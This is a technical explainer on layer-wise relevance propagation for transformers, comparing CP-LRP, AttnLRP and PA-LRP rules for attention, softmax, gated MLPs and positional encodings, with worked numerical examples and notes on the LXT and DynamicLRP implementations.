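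In self-attention every token supplies a query, a key and a value, so a real token rarely influences the output only through attention weights. CP-LRP leaves out that part of its influence, but the token can still receive relevance through its value, and through the residual stream if it sits at the position that produces the output. The omission should matter little if a sentiment classifier mostly adds up the content of words like "best", and a great deal if the model's task is to find the right word to copy.

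Treating attention weights as constants also loses relevance more completely for components than for tokens. Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP cannot explain anything inside the query and key matrices, since every entry there has zero relevance on every prompt. The same holds for any earlier head or neuron whose output later layers use only to compute queries and keys.

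## Passing relevance through the attention weights

Attention weights depend on the input, so Achtibat and colleagues want the queries and keys to receive part of the relevance. Their argument is strongest for tasks that depend mainly on where the model attends. In the indirect object prompt, the model could copy either "Ben" or "Anna", and it answers correctly only if some head attends to the right name. An earlier component that causes this by changing the head's query has arguably solved the task, yet CP-LRP gives it no relevance for doing so. Mixture-of-experts models raise the same problem outside attention. A small router network uses a softmax to weight the contributions of several MLPs, and treating those weights as constants leaves the choice of expert unexplained.

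A small attention head illustrates the rules. Its query attends to two tokens with matching scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 3. The softmax gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881 × 1 + 0.119 × 3 = 1.238. This output is the number to explain in what follows, so its relevance is also 1.238. Equal scores would have given an output of 2, so the difference in scores lowered it by 0.762. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 0.881 and 0.358 to the two values and none to the scores.

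Passing some relevance to the attention scores requires one rule for the product of the attention weights and values and another for the softmax. Researchers tried several versions of both rules before AttnLRP.

### Earlier rules and why relevance exploded

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied LRP to a recurrent Chinese–English translation model with attention to see which words contributed to its hidden states, for example when it wrongly repeated a word. Their rule divides the relevance of a product between its two factors in proportion to their values. If the product 2 × 3 has relevance 6, the factors receive 2.4 and 3.6. This conserves relevance, but in 20 × 0.3, which is also 6, the first factor receives 98.5% of the relevance. Factors of 3 and −2.9, which add up to 0.1, receive 30 and −29 times the product's relevance.

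Ding and colleagues ignored non-linear activation functions. Achtibat and colleagues assume that this included the softmax, in which case each attention weight's relevance goes directly to its score. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied the same rules to a transformer to rank its heads. They propagated relevance back only as far as the heads' layer, not to the input words.

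Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) propagated relevance all the way to the input in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They wanted to know what proportion of each predicted word came from the source sentence and what proportion from the translation so far, which requires shares that add up to a fixed total. They approximated the softmax by linear terms plus a constant and divided the constant equally among the scores, as they also did for LayerNorm. For the linear parts, they used a rule that counts only positive contributions, because heatmaps that included negative ones looked unreasonable to them. Achtibat and colleagues show that this rule, applied to both factors of a matrix product, gives the full relevance to each, so the total doubles.

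Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had already proved that the standard rule conserves relevance for sums but not for matrix products. They also showed that relevance scores can become very large even when their total is conserved. For example, if a residual connection adds 22,026 and −22,025 to get 1, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 22,026 and −22,025.

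Their fix rescales the relevance of the two inputs after every such operation so that neither total can exceed the original. In this example both terms end up with about 0.5, which is stable, although the term that lowered the sum now has a positive share. In a matrix product, where both factors have received the full relevance, the rescaling halves the relevance of each. Chefer and colleagues then multiplied the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients, dropped the negative results, averaged over heads and combined the layers by matrix multiplication. This produces a heatmap for a class, but its values are no longer shares of the logit. Achtibat and colleagues describe them as approximating a mean squared relevance, and the method gives no relevance to neurons outside the attention weights.

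These treatments of the softmax share a weakness that appears only one layer further back. The second token in the example has a score of 0 but a weight of 0.119. Suppose the weight has a relevance of 0.179, which passes unchanged to the score. The score is a sum of products of query and key entries, for instance 3 and −3. The ε-rule then divides 0.179 in proportion to 3 and −3, with a denominator of 0 + ε. If ε is $10^{-6}$, the two products receive about 536,000 and −536,000, and propagation to the layer below starts from these values. Three such steps in a row would multiply relevance by more than $10^{15}$. Sharing a constant equally among the scores has the same effect, as it does in LayerNorm.

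Achtibat and colleagues compared propagation rules on Llama 2-7B, using a passage about Mount Everest and a question about the height that climbers reached in 1922. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, relevance values stayed between −4 and 4. When they passed relevance straight through the softmax or shared its constant term equally among the inputs, values reached $\pm 10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. AttnLRP highlighted the correct token most strongly, while CP-LRP concentrated on the start-of-text token and also highlighted irrelevant words such as "attracts".

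This is a single prompt, and it does not test the earlier methods as published, because Achtibat and colleagues changed only the softmax and kept their own rules everywhere else. In the example above, the positive-only rule of Voita and colleagues would have divided the 0.179 by 3, not by ε. However, Achtibat and colleagues report that the methods of Voita and Chefer were unstable in preliminary experiments, so they left both out of their comparisons.

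### Half to the weights, half to the values

AttnLRP divides the matrix product $O = AV$ into two steps. Each output entry is a sum of terms, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, and the ε-rule splits its relevance among the terms in proportion to their size. In the example, the two terms receive 0.881 and 0.358. Each term is then a product of one attention weight and one value entry, and the half rule gives half of its relevance to each factor. Together, the two steps give

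$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

The weights therefore receive 0.440 and 0.179, or 0.619 in total, and the values receive the same amounts.

One of Achtibat and colleagues' two justifications for the equal split is a Taylor expansion. The tangent to $f(a, v) = av$ at the point (2, 3) has a linear term of 6 for each factor and a constant of −6. Each factor ends up with 3 if the two share the constant equally, or if the constant is dropped and the linear terms are rescaled to sum to 6, the value of the product. With $N$ factors, each receives $1/N$ of the relevance.

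The other justification uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It starts with all factors at a baseline, here zero, sets them to their real values one at a time, and records how much the product changes at each step. For 2 × 3, setting the 2 first changes nothing, because 2 × 0 is 0, and then setting the 3 adds 6. In the other order, setting the 2 adds the 6. Averaging over the two orders assigns 3 to each factor.

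This argument uses a baseline of zero, which is awkward for attention weights because they always sum to 1. Without the scores, the weights would be equal, so 0.5 is a reasonable baseline for the weights in the example. The first token has a weight of 0.881 and a value of 1, and the baseline for the value is still zero. If the weight changes first, it receives 0 and the value receives 0.881. If the value changes first, it receives 0.5 and the weight receives the remaining 0.381. On average the weight receives 0.190 and the value 0.690, so the weight's share is 22% rather than half. The half rule is natural if both factors are treated alike, but it is not mathematically required for attention.

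The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys that produces the attention scores. Half of each score's relevance goes to the query and half to the key. Each half is divided among the vector's entries in proportion to the products of matching query and key entries.

### The softmax rule and its bias term

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses the tangent at the present scores. Let $s_i$ be the scores and $a_i$ the weights. The derivative of $a_j$ with respect to $s_i$ is $a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is again 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. So each weight equals

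$$a_j = \sum_i s_i\, a_j (\delta_{ij} - a_i) + b_j$$

with a bias term $b_j$ that makes up the difference. Score $i$ receives the fraction of $R(a_j)$ that its term contributes to $a_j$, which is $s_i(\delta_{ij} - a_i)$. Adding up over all the weights gives the softmax rule:

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

In the example, the first score receives a relevance of 2 × (0.440 − 0.881 × 0.619) = −0.210. The second score is 0, so it receives none. The weights held a total of 0.619, so the bias term absorbs 0.619 + 0.210 = 0.829.

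Ali and colleagues reject bias terms of this kind, but Achtibat and colleagues allow one here because the softmax returns equal, nonzero weights when all the scores are zero. In the example, the weights would then be 0.5 each and the head would output 2 without any matching between the query and the keys. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the scores should not have to account for that part of the output, since no score caused it.

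The argument supports a bias term of 0.5 for each weight, but the tangent's bias terms are 0.671 and 0.329. The tangent's bias terms always sum to 1, as the weights do, but they include the error from approximating a curve with a straight line. Some of the relevance that goes to the bias terms therefore belongs to the scores.

However, forcing the bias term to zero also causes problems. The table shows what happens to the 0.619 of relevance on the attention weights under four treatments of the softmax.

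| Treatment of the softmax | Score of 2 | Score of 0 | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass each weight's relevance to its score | 0.440 | 0.179 | 0 |
| Share the bias term equally | 0.205 | 0.415 | 0 |
| Leave out the bias term and rescale | 0.619 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the bias term (AttnLRP) | −0.210 | 0 | 0.829 |

The top two rows give relevance to a score of 0, which led to the explosion. The third row avoids this but gets the sign wrong. The first score lowers the second token's weight, so its linear term there is −0.210, while the weight is positive. Dividing the linear term by itself turns the negative influence into a positive share. Achtibat and colleagues warn of such sign flips. Their own rule avoids the explosion because $R(s_i)$ contains the factor $s_i$. This factor cancels when the next rule divides by the score, leaving only the bracket, which stays moderate.

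### Why a score can have negative relevance

The first token has 88% of the attention but contributes only 71% of the output, because its value of 1 is below the average of 1.238. Attending to it more would pull the output down, so its score has negative relevance. If the two values change places, the first token's value becomes 3, the output 2.762, and the relevance of the first score +0.210. With the half rule in front of it, the softmax rule amounts to

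$$R(s_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_i\, a_i (v_i - o)$$

when the relevance of the head equals its output $o$. This is half of what Gradient×Input assigns to the score.

The sign is right in both cases, but the size is too small. The matching lowered the output by 0.762, but the first score receives only −0.210. The equal split with the values accounts for 0.210 of the missing 0.552, because it halves the −0.420 that Gradient×Input would assign. Saturation accounts for the other 0.342. Raising the first score lowers the output at a rate of 0.5 when the scores are equal, but at a rate of only 0.21 once the first score reaches 2.

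The total relevance over a row of scores is also safer to interpret than the share of a single score. The second score receives no relevance because it happens to be 0, although raising it would raise the output. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 3 and 1 produce exactly the same weights and output as 2 and 0. The rule gives them relevances of −0.315 and 0.105. The sum is still −0.210, but the second score's share has changed from zero to positive even though the head's behavior is the same.

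### In what sense AttnLRP conserves relevance

The query and the first key each receive half of the −0.210. This completes the relevance of the head, and the table compares it with the results of the two other methods.

| Recipient | Gradient×Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| Second value | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.179 |
| First key | −0.420 | 0 | −0.105 |
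| Second key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query | −0.420 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Total for the inputs | 0.398 | 1.238 | 0.409 |
| Left over | 0.840 | 0 | 0.829 |

With AttnLRP, only a third of the head's relevance reaches the values, keys and query. The matrix-product rule conserves relevance exactly apart from ε, and so does the normalization rule, which AttnLRP shares with CP-LRP. The softmax rule conserves it only if the bias term counts as a recipient. Following Bach and colleagues, who treat a bias as an extra neuron with an activation of 1, Achtibat and colleagues do count it, but they concede that this "technically violates the conservation property", because the bias term passes no relevance on to earlier layers.

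*HiLRP* describes AttnLRP's rules as preserving conservation through a transformer block, which is true only in this wider sense. If the aim is to read a token's relevance as its share of the logit, the narrower sense is the one that matters, and there AttnLRP can fall far short. Using the covariance from the analysis of Gradient×Input, the amount that reaches the inputs of a head is

$$\sum_i R(v_i) + \sum_i R(k_i) + R(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(o + \text{Cov}_a(s, v)\big)$$

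When the covariance of scores and values is zero, Gradient×Input conserves relevance in the head, while AttnLRP loses half of it. AttnLRP conserves relevance only when the covariance equals the head's output.

Some heads attend almost entirely to one token. With attention scores of 10 and 0, for example, the first weight is 0.99995 and the softmax rule gives the first score almost no relevance. The value still receives its half, which Achtibat and colleagues give as the reason relevance keeps flowing through such a head much as in CP-LRP. The bias term absorbs the other half. A token whose content passes through three such heads on its way to the output therefore keeps one eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would give it along that path, while content that stays in the residual stream loses none at these heads. So AttnLRP can favour short paths over long ones for reasons unrelated to the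 model.

A saturated softmax loses more relevance outside attention, where there are no values to carry the other half. If LRP starts from the predicted probability of a word and the model is nearly certain of that word, the bias term absorbs nearly all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues suggest raising the softmax temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. They did not test this; all their LRP experiments start from the logit.

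Experiments are needed to tell whether a partly lossy account of the queries and keys is better than none. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* identifies the softmax step as a major source of attribution error, but Achtibat and colleagues got better results in their own tests when they included it.

### Vision transformers and the γ-rule

Achtibat and colleagues found that the ε-rule gives noisy heatmaps in vision transformers. They attribute this to gradient shattering, where the gradient in networks with many layers can vary erratically with the input, which makes methods that use it noisy. They saw no noise in language models and suspect that this has to do with text being made of discrete tokens, but they did not test the idea.

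Their remedy is the γ-rule, an older LRP rule for linear layers that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to output $j$, and $z_{ij}^+$ for its positive part, which is 0 if the contribution is negative. For a positive output $z_j$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j$$

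For a negative output, the negative parts replace the positive ones. The unit in the earlier example has contributions of 6 and −5.9, an output of 0.1 and a relevance of 1. With γ = 0, the shares are 60 and −59, as under the ε-rule without ε. With γ = 1, they are 12/6.1 = 1.97 and −5.9/6.1 = −0.97. The shares still sum to 1, but they are no longer far larger than their sum. As γ grows, the negative share shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches the positive-only rule that Voita and colleagues used.

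A drawback of the γ-rule is that it understates evidence against the output. It also requires tuning γ for each model and dataset, which Achtibat and colleagues list as a limitation.

The AttnLRP paper applies the γ-rule to the convolutional layers and the linear layers of the MLPs, and keeps the ε-rule inside attention. It tests this on ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, by removing image patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, and AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19. Almost all of the gain came from the linear layers, and passing relevance through the softmax added little.

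For the softmax itself, Achtibat and colleagues also offer a positive-only version:

$$R(s_i) = \sum_j \frac{\big(s_i\, a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i)\big)^+}{\sum_k \big(s_k\, a_j(\delta_{kj} - a_k)\big)^+ + b_j^+}\, R(a_j)$$

They recommend it for making the heatmaps of vision transformers more faithful, but it can change the meaning of a score's relevance. In the two-token head, it keeps the first score's positive effect on its own weight, which contributes 0.105, and drops the score's negative effect on the other weight. The score's relevance changes from −0.210 to +0.105, although raising the score still lowers the output.

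This version also takes more computation than the ordinary softmax rule. Where speed matters, Achtibat and colleagues advise freezing the attention weights in vision transformers, as CP-LRP does, so that no relevance passes through the softmax. This also removes one source of noise. All other components keep the AttnLRP rules, with the γ-rule on linear layers only. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by the small difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on models that have only standard attention and MLP layers.

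Many newer vision models depart from this standard design, for example by merging neighbouring patches between layers or restricting attention to small windows. AttnLRP has no rules for several of these operations, and *HiLRP* adds them. Using ordinary gradients in their place brings back the problem with normalization layers. When *HiLRP* tested this on five such models, relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times its original size. The heatmaps still located the object well, so a test of localization alone would not have revealed the error.

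### A share of relevance for positions

Attention alone treats tokens as an unordered set, so transformers need positional encodings to represent each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers give these encodings no relevance of their own. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair, a token and its position, and uses AttnLRP's rules for the rest of the network.

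The simplest case is a learned encoding, where the model adds a vector for each position to the token's vector. The ε-rule for sums applies directly. If an entry of 4 consists of 3 from the token and 1 from the position, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1. An explanation that reports only the token's share omits a quarter of the relevance. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, the positional part made up 16.75% of the total in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

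Llama and many other language models use rotary encodings instead. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their product reflects the distance between the two tokens. In every layer, a query or key is thus the product of a rotation matrix and a vector computed from the token. Bakish and colleagues apply the half rule to this product as well. The rotation matrix at position $i$ receives

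$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde{k}_i)$$

where $\tilde{q}_i$ and $\tilde{k}_i$ are the rotated query and key. In the small head, half of the −0.105 on the first key would go to its rotation. With frozen attention weights there would be nothing to divide. If one wants to explain how word order affects a model with rotary encodings, this is a further reason to pass relevance through the softmax. The rule for learned encodings, by contrast, works with any LRP method.

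Bakish and colleagues show why positions matter by constructing a model whose output depends only on the distance between two tokens. It uses ALiBi, an encoding that adds a term proportional to this distance to each matching score. The weights that compute queries, keys and values from the tokens are all zero, and the output comes from a bias in the values. In this extreme case, standard LRP misses the effect of position entirely and gives both tokens a relevance of zero, while PA-LRP can assign relevance to their positions.

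However, their rule for ALiBi looks fragile. It uses the rule for sums to split the relevance of the distance $i - j$ between the two position numbers. For neighbouring tokens at positions 1,000 and 999, the positions receive 1,000 and −999 times the relevance of the distance. The same near-cancellation makes the ε-rule unstable elsewhere. Their experiments don't test this rule, since they cover only models with rotary and learned encodings.

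At the end, PA-LRP adds up the relevance of the token and of its positions in all layers, keeping only positive entries. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance if the underlying LRP method does, which for AttnLRP requires counting the bias terms. Even then, dropping the negative entries breaks conservation, so the final scores rank the tokens but do not add up to the logit.

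They evaluated the method with perturbation tests like those of Ali and colleagues, adding or removing input tokens in order of relevance. The table includes a variant that uses only the positional relevance. A larger area under the curve and a smaller error are better.

| Model and test | Measure | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, IMDB, adding | Area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
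| Llama 2-7B, IMDB, adding | Error | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Llama 2-7B, IMDB, removing | Error | 6.55 | 6.82 | 6.33 |
| TinyLlama, IMDB, adding | Error | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| TinyLlama, IMDB, removing | Error | 4.03 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple choice, adding | Area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3-8B, next word, adding | Area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

PA-LRP is usually better than AttnLRP, mostly by a few percent. Bakish and colleagues claim it is better on every measure for the models trained on IMDB, but on TinyLlama its error when removing tokens is slightly higher. The 51% reduction in error they report for TinyLlama comes from the positions-only variant, while PA-LRP itself reduces error by 39%.

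Bakish and colleagues were surprised to find that positional relevance alone does about as well as AttnLRP. This may be partly because the two are not independent in rotary models. The rotation matrix at each position receives half of the relevance that AttnLRP has already assigned to the query and key there, so its relevance probably also reflects how much the token at that position matters.

The gain also depends on how the method adds up relevance across layers. Bakish and colleagues repeated the IMDB test on Llama 2-7B without collecting positive relevance separately in each layer. The area when adding tokens fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. Propagating relevance to positions did not by itself improve the explanations in this test.

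The results on images are also mixed. On all three sizes of DeiT, PA-LRP separated objects from the background better than AttnLRP did, and for Tiny, the smallest, the overlap with the object's true outline rose from 52.9% to 55.9%. PA-LRP was also better at identifying patches that the model can do without. But in tests that removed the most relevant patches first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, including both for Tiny.

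## Gated and smooth activations, and the full rule set as a modified gradient

The ε-rule covers the linear layers that make up most of an MLP. The smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU need a separate rule, as does the product in a gated MLP, where both factors depend on the input.

### The identity rule for GELU and SiLU

Achtibat and colleagues argue that because an activation function has one input and one output, the input must receive all of the output's relevance. This is the identity rule, which they also use for the division in normalization layers.

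Gradient×Input gives a different result. The table shows the relevance it assigns to GELU's input when the output's relevance equals the output.

| Input | GELU output | Gradient×Input | Identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.996 | 3.036 | 2.996 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.841 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.083 | −0.159 |

The error is largest for inputs near 1.4 and −1.4 and shrinks toward zero as inputs approach zero or become much larger in magnitude. At −1 even the sign is wrong, because GELU's slope is negative to the left of its minimum near −0.75.

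To get the identity rule from a gradient, write the function as the input times a factor, and freeze the factor:

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x \cdot [\Phi(x)]_{\text{const}}, \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}\right]_{\text{const}}$$

The backward pass now uses the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve, whereas Gradient×Input uses the slope of the tangent. The line gives the right output without a constant, so no bias term absorbs relevance. Integrated gradients along a path from zero to the input would give the same share, because the line's slope is the curve's average slope between those two points. For ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, the slope is 0 or 1 and the line coincides with the tangent, so Gradient×Input conserves relevance in ReLU networks.

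The rule is safe only for functions that map zero to zero. With a sigmoid, which maps 0 to 0.5, it can cause the same instability as passing relevance straight through the softmax.

### Halving or freezing the gate

As in LayerNorm, the total of Gradient×Input is the rate at which the output grows when all inputs grow by the same factor $t$. A product of two factors grows by $t^2$, so at $t = 1$ this rate is twice the output. For 2 × 3 = 6, there are two simple ways to get back to a total of 6:

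| Method | Share of the 2 | Share of the 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Freeze the 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both repairs conserve relevance, so conservation cannot decide between them.

The argument for freezing the gate is that it only controls how much of the other factor's content passes through. This describes an LSTM reasonably well, since its gates lie between 0 and 1, and it matches how CP-LRP treats attention weights. It fits Llama's gated MLP, SwiGLU, less well. The gate there is $\text{SiLU}(W_g x)$ (SiLU is also called Swish), which can take values such as 5 or −0.2, so it affects the size and sign of the output much as the other factor does.

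The case for halving is clearest when the gate has no activation function. The output of one neuron is then $(\sum_i a_i x_i)(\sum_j b_j x_j)$, where $a$ holds the gate's weights and $b$ the content's. This product expands to a sum of terms $a_i b_j x_i x_j$. The half rule splits each term equally between $x_i$ and $x_j$, whereas freezing the gate gives the whole term to $x_j$. With a frozen gate, swapping the roles of gate and content would therefore change the shares, even though the neuron's output would stay the same.

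Freezing the gate, like freezing attention weights, also hides inputs that act as a switch. If the gate responds to the word "Paris" while the content is nearly the same on every prompt, "Paris" receives no relevance through this neuron. The half rule gives it half, which is arguably still too little, since "Paris" accounts for all of the difference between prompts with and without it. Another weakness of halving is that the shares for a product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ depend on which two factors the model multiplies first.

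The equal split was used before it was derived. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues used a rescaling to keep their method stable, which had the side effect of halving the relevance of both factors in a matrix product. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues presented the equal split as a new rule for any number of factors and supported it with the Taylor and Shapley arguments. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call it the half rule and credit it to two earlier publications, one of which they also credit with the identity rule for activations.

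Achtibat and colleagues also compared halving with freezing in gated MLPs. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such layers, so the comparison extends CP-LRP by treating the SiLU factor as a constant. With AttnLRP's rules already in place for attention, they replaced the frozen gate with the half rule and the identity rule. On Llama 2-7B, the area between the two perturbation curves, where larger is better, rose from 2.09 to 2.50 on movie reviews and from 9.49 to 10.93 on Wikipedia text. On Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, they asked questions about a passage and checked whether the most relevant token lay in the correct answer. It did for 70% of the questions with the frozen gate and 78% with the new rules. Extending the new rules to the router that weights the experts raised the figure to 96%.

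These gains are consistent, but Achtibat and colleagues tested the half rule and the identity rule only together. They also did not test freezing the content and passing relevance through the gate, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the gate.

### One gated MLP from output to input

A small example shows how the rules work together. Let the residual stream at one position hold the numbers 7 and 1. In the forward pass, the block computes the following:

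- RMSNorm divides both numbers by their root mean square, √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, which gives 1.4 and 0.2.
- The gate has weights 1/2 and 2, so its input is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. SiLU multiplies this by 0.75 and returns 0.825.
- The content has weights 2 and −4, so it is 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.
- The neuron's activation is 0.825 × 2 = 1.65. Its output weight is 2, so the MLP adds 3.3 to the 7 in the residual stream.

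The new value is 10.3. Let its relevance also be 10.3, and go backward:

| Operation | Rule | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 3.3 | ε-rule | 7 to the residual stream, 3.3 to the MLP |
| Output weight | ε-rule | 3.3 to the neuron |
| Gate × content | Half rule | 1.65 to the gate, 1.65 to the content |
| SiLU | Identity rule | 1.65 to the gate's input |
| Gate's input, 0.7 + 0.4 | ε-rule | 1.05 and 0.60 |
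| Content, 2.8 − 0.8 | ε-rule | 2.31 and −0.66 |
| RMSNorm | Identity rule | 3.36 and −0.06 |

The 7 receives 1.05 + 2.31 = 3.36 through the MLP, and the 1 receives 0.60 − 0.66 = −0.06. Adding the 7 from the residual stream brings the total to 10.3 again.

Freezing the gate would send all of the MLP's 3.3 through the content, giving 4.62 to the large entry and −1.32 to the small one. But the small entry actually raises the output, since setting it to zero while keeping the scale at 5 lowers the MLP's output from 3.30 to 2.62. It raises the output through the gate more than it lowers it through the content. The half rule's −0.06 is closer to the true effect but still too low, because it counts only half of the joint effect of the two entries and because the factor of 0.75 would fall to 0.67 if the small entry were set to zero.

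Plain Gradient×Input makes three errors in this block. The product doubles the 3.3 to 6.6, the slope of SiLU raises it to 7.5, and RMSNorm then cancels almost all of it. Through the MLP, the two entries get −0.06 and 0.06, which sum to zero.

### The rules for a whole block

The table lists the rules for every operation in a block such as Llama's. In the right-hand column, the backward pass treats values in square brackets marked "const" as constants, and $P$ is the product in question.

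| Operation | Rule | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers and additions | ε-rule with ε = 0 | Unchanged |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | Identity rule for the division, ε-rule for centering | $(x - \text{E}[x]) \,/\, [\text{scale}]_{\text{const}}$; RMSNorm has no centering |
| GELU, SiLU | Identity rule | $x \cdot [f(x)/x]_{\text{const}}$ |
| Gate × content | Half rule | $\tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}[P]_{\text{const}}$ |
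| Attention in CP-LRP | ε-rule on the values, weights frozen | $[A]_{\text{const}}\,V$ |
| Attention products in AttnLRP ($AV$ and $QK^\top$) | ε-rule, then half rule | $\tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}[P]_{\text{const}}$ |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | Softmax rule | Unchanged |
| Rotary position encodings | ε-rule, with the rotation as a fixed matrix | Unchanged |

The two camps differ only in the attention rows. If the attention weights are constant, no relevance reaches the softmax or the product of queries and keys, so their rows no longer matter. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this frozen version and combine it with the half rule for gates, so freezing attention weights doesn't require freezing gates. A mixture-of-experts router adds a softmax and a product, for which AttnLRP uses the same two rules as in attention.

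The expression for the half rule works because adding half of a number to the other half returns the same number. The backward pass sees only the half that is not constant, so it halves the gradient. In PyTorch, a gated MLP with the full set of rules takes four lines:

```python
g = W_g(x)
gate = g * torch.sigmoid(g).detach()
p = gate * W_1(x)
y = W_2(0.5 * p + 0.5 * p.detach())
```

### Backpropagation through a replacement model

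With these changes, ordinary backpropagation computes relevance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the result as a replacement model with the same forward pass as the original and a modified backward pass.

Let $\rho_i$ be the modified gradient of the score with respect to an activation $x_i$. The relevance of that activation is

$$R_i = x_i\,\rho_i$$

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call $\rho_i$ the propagation coefficient. One backward pass computes it for every input, head and neuron, so it can replace the gradient in attribution patching.

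A short calculation shows when the replacement model conserves relevance. Let $\tilde{J}_{ji}$ be the modified slope of an operation's output $y_j$ with respect to its input $x_i$. The backward pass computes $\rho_i = \sum_j \tilde{J}_{ji}\,\rho_j$, so the relevance of the inputs sums to

$$\sum_i x_i\,\rho_i = \sum_j \rho_j \sum_i \tilde{J}_{ji}\,x_i$$

If the inner sum equals $y_j$, the right side is $\sum_j y_j\,\rho_j$, the relevance of the outputs. For relevance to be conserved, each operation's inputs, multiplied by their modified slopes, must therefore add up to its output. For 2 × 3 under the half rule, the modified slopes are 1.5 and 1, and 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 6. For GELU at −1, the modified slope is 0.159, and −1 × 0.159 = −0.159, which is GELU's output. In the table above, only AttnLRP's softmax fails this test, apart from the biases in linear and normalization layers.

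The modified gradient never divides by an activation, since $\rho$ is already the ratio of relevance to activation. Two large terms that nearly cancel can still receive large shares of opposite sign. The γ-rule for vision transformers needs more than a few constants because it treats each contribution according to its sign.

### Implementations: LXT and DynamicLRP

One can also program the rules directly. Achtibat and colleagues write the general step as

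$$R^{\,l-1} = x \odot J^\top \big(R^{\,l} \oslash (f(x) + \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\oslash$ divides entry by entry. At each operation the program divides the relevance by the output, runs the operation's ordinary backward step with the matrix of slopes $J$, and multiplies the result by the input. This follows the formulas closely and makes each layer's relevance easy to inspect, but it adds a division and a multiplication to every operation.

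Achtibat and colleagues published their rules as a library called LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers). It includes such an explicit implementation, which the documentation describes as slow. The documentation also says that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report in *Always Keep Your Promises* that LXT supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, and that each of these needs its own modified copy of the model code. This is a competitor's description, but any method that edits the forward computation requires someone to find every normalization layer, activation and product in a new architecture.

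Their alternative, DynamicLRP, does not change the model's code. During the forward pass, PyTorch records every tensor operation in a graph, which it later follows backward to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward, applying a relevance rule for each type of operation. A new architecture needs no new rules if all its operations already have them.

LRP needs both terms of a sum to split 10.3 between 7 and 3.3, but the graph stores only what gradients require. The gradient of a sum with respect to each term is always 1, so PyTorch does not store the terms. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds an operation whose output PyTorch did store. It uses that output to recompute the missing terms, splits the relevance, and carries the shares down the path it has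 already searched. Additions, sums, means and three operations that join or separate tensors need promises. A promise has one search branch for each missing term, and a residual connection can make two branches of the same promise wait for each other. When this happens, DynamicLRP lets a branch search ahead past an operation that has not yet received all its relevance.

The modified gradient does not have this problem. It passes the same coefficient to both terms of a sum and needs the terms' values only where their relevance is computed. However, it requires changes to the model's code.

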